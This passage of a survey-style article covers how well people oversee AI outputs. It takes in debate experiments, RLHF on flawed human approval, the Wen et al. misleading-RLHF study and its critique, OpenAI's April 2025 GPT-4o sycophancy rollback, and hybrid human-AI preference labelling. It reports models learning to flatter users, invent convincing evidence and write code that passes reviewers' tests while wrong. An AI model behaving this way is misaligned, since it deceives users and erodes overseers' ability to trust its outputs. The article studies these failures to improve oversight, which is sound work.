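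At Anthropic, a person still has to approve each pull request. That person may be the only judge whose errors don't come from the same model. But output per engineer tripled in a year, so there is more to read, and many pull requests were getting only a quick look even before the AI reviewer was introduced. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

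### When people know the model is usually right

Code reviewers can often test a criticism themselves. It is less clear that criticism helps people who can't, especially if they already expect the model to be right. *Confirmation bias* describes two experiments on this problem, which used difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

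In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to a chatbot about them, and could then change their answers. The conversations raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, significantly below the model's 75%. They would have scored higher by accepting the model's answers without discussion.

Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned tests found no significant benefit. But they were more accurate than the others on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but the result makes sense because someone who has read a good case for each answer has less reason to follow the model.

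The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which people got the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Catching contradictions wouldn't work on a model that is consistently wrong or lies well.

The second experiment gave people more time and let them use the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of research for each. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help with the checking. People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. Legal, medical and language experts judged only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions likely to be useful.

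People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, although some of them earned a $15 bonus for every right answer. A separate group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also got 73% right, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the other groups. If the separate group's errors had been independent of GPT-4's, someone who always chose the right answer when either had it could have scored about 93%. The errors probably overlapped, and ten people is a small sample, but showing people the model's answer first may have prevented them from contributing much of what they could have.

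### Why an earlier experiment looked better

These results conflict with a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model beat both people alone and the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed data from that experiment and found that, on factual questions, people did better when they talked to the model less. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the gap was wider, at 3.6 against 5.8.

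People seem to have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This lets people and the model complement each other, but the advantage comes from people knowing things the model doesn't, rather than from spotting its mistakes, so it would shrink as models learn more.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The pattern also didn't appear in the experiment's other task, understanding a long text. But the proposed strategy would explain why people did worse on the law, medicine and Lojban questions, where they knew little.

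### Letting two models argue

Debate extends two-sided arguments by letting the sides answer each other. It was the least successful display in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, but it has done better in other experiments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o, which included sources and let the judge ask questions, raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy barely changed, going from 61.4% to 60.0%.

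Debate mostly protected judges from bad advice. When the single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge gave up that answer about half the time. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with the adviser and 8.6% of debates. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for human judges. The study used science and technology topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life, so many judges started with a false belief. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns a side. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6%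 after it. With a single adviser, accuracy again changed little (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

A gain of 16 points is large, but the percentages are consistent with a group of only 92 people. Of these, 53 were right after the debate, which is not clearly better than guessing at random. The debate group had also started ten points lower than the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. On a related question that the models had not debated, the improvement was about eight points and could easily have been due to chance. Combining several judges through a weighted vote worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

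Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. Debate can also help human judges and still leave them less accurate than AI judges. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate after debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

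The debate experiments and *Confirmation bias* disagree partly because they used different comparisons. The debate experiments used an adviser that was wrong half the time, which is easy to beat. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges who heard a single adviser were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they had responded the same way to an adviser that was right about 70% of the time, they would have been as accurate as judges who heard a debate. Above 70%, simply accepting the adviser's answer would have been more accurate than either method. The model in *Confirmation bias* was right 75% of the time, so it isn't surprising that two-sided arguments brought no overall gain. Debate is more useful when a model is less reliable than that, or when developers suspect that it might argue for an answer it knows to be wrong.

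## Training a model on approval from people who miss its errors

If developers train a model on the approval of people who overlook some of its mistakes, it can become persuasive without anyone intending it. When reviewers approve a wrong answer in a test, they misjudge only that answer. In training, their approval also makes the model more likely to give similar answers, so their mistakes change what they review next.

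### How training selects the errors that reviewers miss

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of plain errors, such as a sum that doesn't add up, but only 30% of convincing ones, such as an invented quotation that fits the argument. A model gives 100 wrong answers, 80 with plain errors and 20 with convincing ones. The reviewers approve 16 of the plain errors and 14 of the convincing ones, a total of 30. Now suppose training shifts the mix to 20 plain errors and 80 convincing ones. The reviewers approve 4 of the plain errors and 56 of the convincing ones, a total of 60. The model is no more accurate than before, but equally careful reviewers approve twice as many of its wrong answers. A developer who measures progress by approval will think the model has improved.

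This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. In the simplest kind of training, the model learns to imitate the answers that reviewers approved. In the example, 14 of the 30 approved wrong answers are convincing, so the share of the model's wrong answers that are convincing rises from 20% to 47%. A second round raises it to about 75%.

Training on flawed approval can still make a model more accurate. Suppose the model also gave 100 right answers at the start, and reviewers approve 90% of right answers. After the same two rounds, 86% of its answers are right, up from 50%. But the reviewers now catch only 42% of its errors, down from 70%, because most of the remaining errors are convincing. A developer who measured the reviewers' accuracy before training would trust them too much afterwards. Whether training mainly makes a model more accurate or more convincing depends on which is easier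 to learn.

RLHF works through a reward model instead of direct imitation, but it can strengthen a bias in a similar way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, which researchers call sycophancy. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, their result simplifies to:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(training pressure × score gap)

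The score gap is how much higher the reward model scores agreement than correction. The training pressure sets how far the model can move from its original behaviour to get a higher score. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of 0.41. With a pressure of 5, a model that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training would agree with 66% afterwards. A model that rarely agreed with them before training would be much less affected, rising from 1% to 7%.

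To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Half of the answers agreed with the user and half corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, so the same reward model can increase flattery on some topics while reducing it on most.

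### An experiment with time-limited reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models trained on a flawed reward would mislead real people. It used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve set problems.

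The 35 people who reviewed the story answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could read the story and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering reviewed the programs. They had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it on test cases they wrote. For each task, the reviewers judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training. They didn't know which answers came from after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

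The researchers trained the story model with two different reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated the reviewers. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests for the problem.

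| | Stories, specialised reward model | Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in true accuracy | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

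With the specialised reward model, reviewers ended up less accurate than a coin flip. They were trying as hard as before training, since they still used the full three minutes on stories and spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540).

The story model had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence fitted the argument better, and the model switched less often from defending one option to defending the other. The programs became harder to read, so reviewers had to rely on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. For one problem, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the one written after training passed 26.8%. The reviewer rejected the earlier program, whose clear structure made the error easy to find, and approved the later one because it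 passed every test the reviewer had tried.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness, using the gold labels and the full sets of tests. Accuracy then rose, and the share of wrong answers that reviewers approved rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, made the errors harder to spot.

### A story the model couldn't read

The model had little chance to learn to answer the story questions correctly. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original study's software had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could only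 reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their model chose the same answer letter on about 98% of the questions and then argued for it.

They then switched to a newer model, had it reason step by step, and gave the full story to both the model and the Chatbot Arena reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference. It doesn't explain everything, because even without the full story the newer model no longer lost accuracy as its reward rose.

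Wen, the original study's first author, explained that the reward models weren't given the story because human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't seen all of it either. This is a weak defence, because those judges had other help and the reviewers in Wen's study did see the story. An ordinary developer would want the reward model to have at least as much information as the reviewers it stands in for.

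The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues had the computing budget to correct only one of the three setups, and they didn't repeat the human study. Accuracy rose in their corrected version, so reviewers had fewer errors to catch, but the remaining ones could still have been harder to spot, as in the example where accuracy reached 86%. They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't test whether fixing this would have changed the result.

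The 2024 experiment is therefore good evidence that people can miss more errors after a model has trained on a reward that can't distinguish true answers from false ones, but it gives little indication of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar combination of higher ratings and worse answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

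*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examines when in training models begin to give in to users. It covers 13 versions of open models from five families, from before post-training to release. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. When the user named an alternative, most of the further-trained models gave up answers they had held firmly as often as ones they had held loosely. Their further training included imitating example answers as well as preference training, so the pattern alone doesn't show that training on human approval caused this.

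### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a real product involves approval from users rather than paid reviewers. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), within days of withdrawing an update to GPT‑4o, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

OpenAI was already combining several reward signals to train GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. These signals measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written standard for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

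OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the new model. The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI next gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it.

Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over these impressions.

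The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds details that OpenAI left out. Users in the trial were more likely to come back to the new version every day, and daily and weekly return visits had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said the team responsible for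 ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem. If they are right, decision-makers had a more specific warning than OpenAI's account suggests.

### Several favourable results from one source

The user trial failed as a check because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. Training used thumbs-up ratings, and the trial looked at thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage. If people enjoy flattery, all three measures rise together, so their agreement was no more reassuring than a good result on one of them. The trial's users may not have been the people whose ratings went into training, but they could easily share the same bias.

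The offline tests, which didn't depend on users' tastes, failed for a different reason. None of them measured flattery, so their good results didn't show whether the model flattered users. Only the expert testers had noticed the problem.

A hypothetical example shows how much weight the expert testers' objection deserved. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposed updates are too flattering and 80 are good. The user trial passes 90% of the flattering updates, because users like them, and 80% of the good ones. Then 18 flattering updates and 64 good ones pass, so 22% of the passing updates are too flattering, slightly more than before the trial. Now suppose the testers object to 60% of flattering updates and 10% of good ones. They would object to about 11 of the flattering updates that passed and 6 of the good ones, so an update that passed the trial but drew an objection would have a 63% chance of being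 too flattering.

The real rates are unknown, and the testers at OpenAI may have raised more false alarms than this. But a favourable trial could cancel out their objection only if flattering updates were less likely than good ones to pass it, and OpenAI had little reason to expect that. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had pointed out months earlier that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback.

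Shapira and colleagues expect training to produce more flattery when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person often shares the false belief in the answer, while an independent rater may not. They haven't tested this. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products, but doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how far training on paid raters' judgements also misleads people.

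### Flattery since the withdrawal

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to approve each model's behaviour explicitly. It said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early.

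The withdrawal only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called the restored version, from late March, too sycophantic. The company kept it because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy. Outside experts found it safer in conversations about mental health, but some users complained that it was cold.

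Chatbots in general still flatter their users. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 11 models from several companies, published in *Science* in March 2026. The study used about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and most commenters on each post had decided against the writer. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In an experiment with 2,405 people, those who talked to a flattering AI became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

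Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, are more optimistic about the consequences. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions about matters such as investments, charity and public policy, and to say beforehand which way they were leaning. The chatbot they consulted gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because the slanted advice still contained useful information. People found a more flattering version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. So users don't necessarily want as much flattery as possible, although in the earlier experiment with three assistants a small majority chose the flattering one. The decisions were also mostly impersonal, unlike a quarrel with a friend.

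Researchers disagree about whether flattery is increasing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no increase over time. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026) describes a different Stanford study, which repeated tests of 50 known quirks on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically vanished, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with users.

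The choice of test could explain part of the difference. In *FIGS* (2026), a test made up of conversations in which the user sends five messages, only 6% of the sycophantic failures came in the model's first reply, while nearly a third came in the fifth. Testers would therefore miss most of the failures that appear as a user keeps pushing if they compared only first replies, or if they tried many questions but never had a long conversation.

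### Better reviewers, later feedback and a veto

Assistance can reduce the problem if it helps reviewers catch convincing errors. In the first example, raising the catch rate for convincing errors from 30% to 60% would cut approvals after the shift from 60 to 36. Raising the catch rate for plain errors from 80% to 95% would only cut them to 57. This second change would also make training favour convincing errors more strongly, because they would be 14 times as likely as plain ones to win approval, up from 3.5 times.

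Researchers should therefore test critics and other aids on answers from a model that has already trained on human approval. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of assistance hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. McAleese and colleagues took a step in this direction by training CriticGPT on bugs that contractors had planted, but those bugs differ from the ones that training on approval selects. Researchers should also measure reviewers' accuracy again after each round of training, because the errors will have changed. The same applies to research written by AI agents, if people's approval of it is used in training.

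Outcome-based feedback goes further by replacing the reviewer's impression with what actually happened. For a program, that can mean running all the tests instead of the two easiest. Wen and colleagues got encouraging results from training on true correctness, and this remedy deserves priority wherever a reliable outcome exists. For advice about a career or a marriage, the outcome may take years to appear and depend on many things besides the advice. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences so that raters can judge an answer with hindsight, but the feedback then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

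Measuring approval over a longer period doesn't correct for errors that users miss. After the April failure, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. But trial users came back more often to the flattering version, and people in the *Science* study wanted to use the flattering AI again. Someone who never learns that the advice was bad can stay satisfied with it for months. For a useful long-term measure, the developer would have to check whether the advice worked or have someone other than the user judge it.

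Developers can also correct the reward directly by penalizing a model for agreeing with users' false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing this agreement. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, which is hard when a user only hints at an opinion. They haven't tested whether training with this penalty preserves its other benefits. An overly broad penalty could also teach a model to contradict users who are right.

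Letting expert testers stop a release takes far fewer resources, and it would have been enough in April 2025. In the example of 100 updates, a rule that stopped every update the testers objected to would hold back about 6 good updates along with 11 flattering ones. That seems acceptable if the updates are delayed only a week or two while someone designs a test for the suspected problem. Without such a test, the veto could turn into a dispute over taste, since testers can dislike a harmless change of style.

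Expert unease can't replace the other remedies, though. Flattery is easy to notice when it is aimed at someone else, but an invented statistic can fool experts and paid reviewers alike. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers may be misled this way. Testers can object only to errors they notice, so outcome tests matter most for errors that look like correct answers.

A veto also has to survive commercial pressure. In October 2025, six months after the failed update, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In September 2026 OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of GPT-6 Astra, so at least one check on behaviour now has formal power there. Still, whoever can stop a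 release for being too flattering shouldn't also be responsible for meeting a user-growth target.

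## Preference data labelled by people and models together

Before the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI had plenty of feedback from users, but some of it rewarded flattery. Trained raters with instructions can be more careful, but they can't label millions of answers. One compromise is to have people label a small set thoroughly and use models to extend their judgements to a much larger one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the company Skywork AI took this approach in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and trained eight reward models on the 26 million they trusted.

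The pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of the pairs contained text written by language models. The pairs already had labels, so the main task was to find the wrong labels.

### From a small verified set to 26 million pairs

Stage 1 began with 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork data set. For each pair, language models described the task, estimated how objective and controversial the choice was, and wrote guidelines for comparing the two answers. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, corrected these notes and picked the better answer. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a model run any code. They could also consult chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. The pairs they verified became the gold set.

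The team then repeated the same steps eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled and tested it on the gold set.
2. For each gold pair, they searched the unverified pool for similar ones. They took eight if the reward model had got the gold pair wrong, and fewer if it had got it right with high confidence. For example, they took four if it gave the right answer a 60% chance and one if it gave it 90%.
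3. Several language models labelled the new pairs and voted. Their prompts included similar pairs with human labels as examples.
4. People verified more pairs for the gold set.

The reward model's mistakes therefore determined where the labelling effort went. Stage 2 covered the rest of the pool without human labelling. The team trained a second reward model for this stage, using only human-verified pairs. One check kept a pair if the best Stage 1 reward model agreed with its existing label, even narrowly, and sent the other pairs to the language models. A stricter check kept a pair only if the second reward model agreed with its label and so did either the language models or the Stage 1 reward model.

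| Part of the process | Preference pairs | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 80,000 | People with tools, and language models |
| Stage 1 | Under 1 million | People verified under 500,000, and language models labelled others |
| Stage 2 | About 39 million | Reward models and language models |
| Kept for training | 26 million | |
| Discarded | 14 million | |

People may have verified far fewer than 500,000 pairs. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 each, these would have cost between $10,000 and $70,000.

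The best of the eight reward models averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. This small model roughly matched a panel of all the language models used for labelling, which averaged 86.0, and it costs much less to run during training. An experimental version, also trained on discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, averaged 88.6.

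### Was it the people or the volume?

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the seed brought almost no improvement. But a model trained on only 290,000 checked pairs beat the previous best open model.

To isolate the effect of human labels, Liu and colleagues repeated Stage 1 on the same raw pairs without them. The scores are averages across benchmarks:

| How the team selected the pairs | At the start | After eight rounds |
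|---|---|---|
| No selection | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Models only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| People and models | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Models only, plus rejected pairs with labels swapped | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| People and models, plus rejected pairs with labels swapped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points, or 8.5 with the swapped pairs. Swapping the rejected labels helped a lot when people had guided the selection but hardly at all when they hadn't. This suggests models working without people often rejected labels that weren't wrong. The team didn't run Stage 2 without people, so we don't know whether the gap would have held with tens of millions of pairs.

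The people's contribution is less clear. In a smaller experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when they also had the models' notes, and to 74.2 when they had the notes and all the tools. The annotators labelled a different set of pairs each time, and the sets' starting quality differed by up to 0.6 points, so that difference could account for the whole 0.4-point gain from annotators without notes or tools.

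The tools people used included some of the strongest chatbots of the time. Part of the gain credited to people may therefore have come from better models, which they consulted on only a few pairs because running them on the whole pool would have cost too much. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test fully automatic labelling with the latest reasoning models. The models-only result is probably the most out of date, because models have improved so much since 2025.

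The team also checked different labelling methods against verified answers (gold labels). On objective questions, language models alone agreed with 75% of the gold labels, people without AI tools with 81%, and language models guided by human examples with 93%. These results are weaker evidence of complementarity than they seem, because the same team had made the gold labels with the help of AI tools, so the comparison favoured the method most similar to theirs.

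### Which comparisons need a human label

Another way to save human effort is to choose the mixture of human and AI labels directly. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on many different mixtures, then used the results to train a predictor that estimates how good a reward model a new mixture would produce. Their router picks the mixture with the highest estimate from many candidates. The mixtures it chose led to better reward models than all-human or all-AI labels. Unlike the confidence-threshold routing in the fact-checking study, this router estimates how useful a label is for training, not just which judge is more likely to be right.

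In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair, trained a reward model on those labels, and then looked for labels that didn't fit GPT-4o's usual pattern. For example, if GPT-4o usually prefers summaries that include the main point but in one pair chose a summary that leaves it out, the reward model will tend to score the other summary higher, which suggests that the label is a mistake.

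The method reverses the labels that the reward model disagrees with most strongly and sends cases of milder disagreement to people. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, which it counts several times, and on the AI labels that the previous reward model agrees with most strongly. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole data set.

On a set of conversations called HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%, with people labelling only 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. The researchers also trained chatbots on the different labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the model before preference training. These are the shares of comparisons that the newly trained model won:

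| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| 6–7% from people, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| 6–7% from people, chosen by RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All from people | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted mixture beat both all-human and all-AI labels, perhaps because the method also filtered out noisy human labels. However, its margins over all-human labels were only about two points, as determined by an AI judge. The method can also miss mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently, because the reward model learns them as part of the pattern and the wrong labels then look especially trustworthy. People checked a sample of the trustworthy-looking labels, but it was less than 0.1% of the data.

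Choosing which comparisons to label can magnify an AI judge's biases. Suppose the judge overrates long answers about medicine and underrates long answers about cooking. On a typical sample the two biases may cancel out, so the judge looks well calibrated. If a selection rule then picks mostly medical questions because they seem informative, the reward model learns to prefer long answers. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a rule that favours comparisons where the judge's bias is easier to tell apart from what people want. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 AI judges, the rule reduced their estimate of the resulting error in a trained model's choices by 29.1%, compared with a similar rule that ignored bias.

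A developer also has to decide whose preferences to ask about, because an AI rater may predict some people's choices much worse than others'. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, rank each possible human label by roughly this product:

priority = expected error removed × importance of the person × (quality of the person's labels so far + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Quality runs from 0 to 1, and ρ controls how much the method favours people whom the AI rater represents badly. With ρ set to −5, as tested, a label from someone represented with a quality of 0.7 gets about 2.5 times the priority of a label from someone at 0.9, if the two labels would remove the same amount of error and the people are equally important.

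With simulated people labelling 20% of the comparisons, the method closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on all-AI labels and training on all-correct ones. The simulated people were invented profiles with synthetic preferences. Real people are less consistent, so the gain could be smaller with them.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

All of these methods assume that someone can judge the whole comparison, but on harder tasks there may be no such person. A heart specialist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still be sure that it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements.

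Each question has a fixed number of options, and each option belongs to a different specialist's field. The developer picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the option in their field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the developer has the full answer, and if the specialist says no, the developer can rule out that option.

Suppose there are four options and specialists have ruled one out on each of 1,000 questions. The model picks the ruled-out option on 100 of them, so it is certainly wrong on those. But each question has three wrong options, and the specialist ruled out one of them at random, so the developer should expect to catch only a third of the model's errors. The 100 known errors therefore imply about 300 in total, or 70% accuracy. For K options, the general formula is:

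accuracy = (K − 1) × share of questions where the model avoids the ruled-out option − (K − 2)

In the example, this is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples. This holds even if the model always picks the same wrong option, because the developer chooses the specialist without looking at the model's answer.

Ruled-out options give noisier estimates than full answers. With four options and 70% accuracy, a developer needs about 386 ruled-out options to match the precision of 100 full answers. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, the developer needs 7,100. The "yes" replies help, and Yin and colleagues combine both kinds of label by giving more weight to the more precise estimate.

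Specialists' mistakes also matter more. In the four-option example, if specialists wrongly ruled out the model's correct answer on another 20 of the 1,000 questions, the estimate would fall by six points.

The researchers created the specialists' replies from answer keys, so they did not test how reliably real specialists rule out options. On a set of medical abstracts, the ruled-out options alone gave an estimate of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from full answers. The researchers also used such labels to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents, and the resulting systems beat ones designed by hand. However, the method needs a fixed list of options, and many disputes about which answer is better don't have one.

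### How errors in the seed spread

The verified labels in the Skywork pipeline had much more influence than labels in an ordinary data set, where a wrong label is one bad example among millions. They served as examples for the language models, as the test for choosing the best reward model, and as training data for the reward model that filtered Stage 2.

Filtering can turn a reward model's slight bias into a uniform bias in the labels that are kept. Suppose annotators slightly prefer the shorter of two equally good answers, and the reward model trained on their labels learns to give the shorter one a 55% chance of being better. The model then checks 1,000 such pairs, half of them labelled in favour of the shorter answer. Under the stricter Stage 2 check, it rejects all 500 labels that favour the longer answer. Every remaining label favours the shorter answer, even though the model gave it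 only a 55% chance of being better. Swapping the rejected labels would add another 500 examples of the same bias. A real reward model's bias would vary from pair to pair, which would weaken the effect.

The annotators worked from guidelines that language models had written, so they weren't an independent source either. A bias in those guidelines could pass into the human labels and then back to the models as examples. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that following set guidelines may leave out minority preferences.

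People checked a sample of the filter's labels and agreed with 86% of those it kept and 92% of those it swapped. With earlier reward models, agreement was only 71% and 60%, so human guidance clearly helped. But if people disagreed with 14% of all 26 million labels, they would dispute about 3.6 million. In Wu's experiment, swapping a slightly larger share, a sixth of the labels, halved one reward model's score gaps. Wu swapped labels at random, whereas errors from a shared seed can all point in the same direction, which makes them easier for a reward model to learn. The check would also miss any bias that the checkers shared with the original annotators.

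An independent audit, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), found biases in the finished models. It tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. On school mathematics questions, several of the newer models were less likely to prefer the correct answer to a wrong one when the correct answer was long. Their developers had tried to remove the usual preference for long answers and may have overcorrected. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated bluntly to the same answer with an admission of doubt. The audit doesn't trace these biases to Skywork's seed, and a model from another developer could have picked up similar ones from different data.

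Developers can reduce some of a reward model's biases after training. Fein and colleagues identified the pattern in a reward model's internal activity that distinguishes long answers from short ones, then removed it. This reduced the length bias without significantly lowering benchmark accuracy. The method also worked for a bias involving expressions of doubt, but not for sycophancy, which doesn't seem to correspond to one simple pattern.

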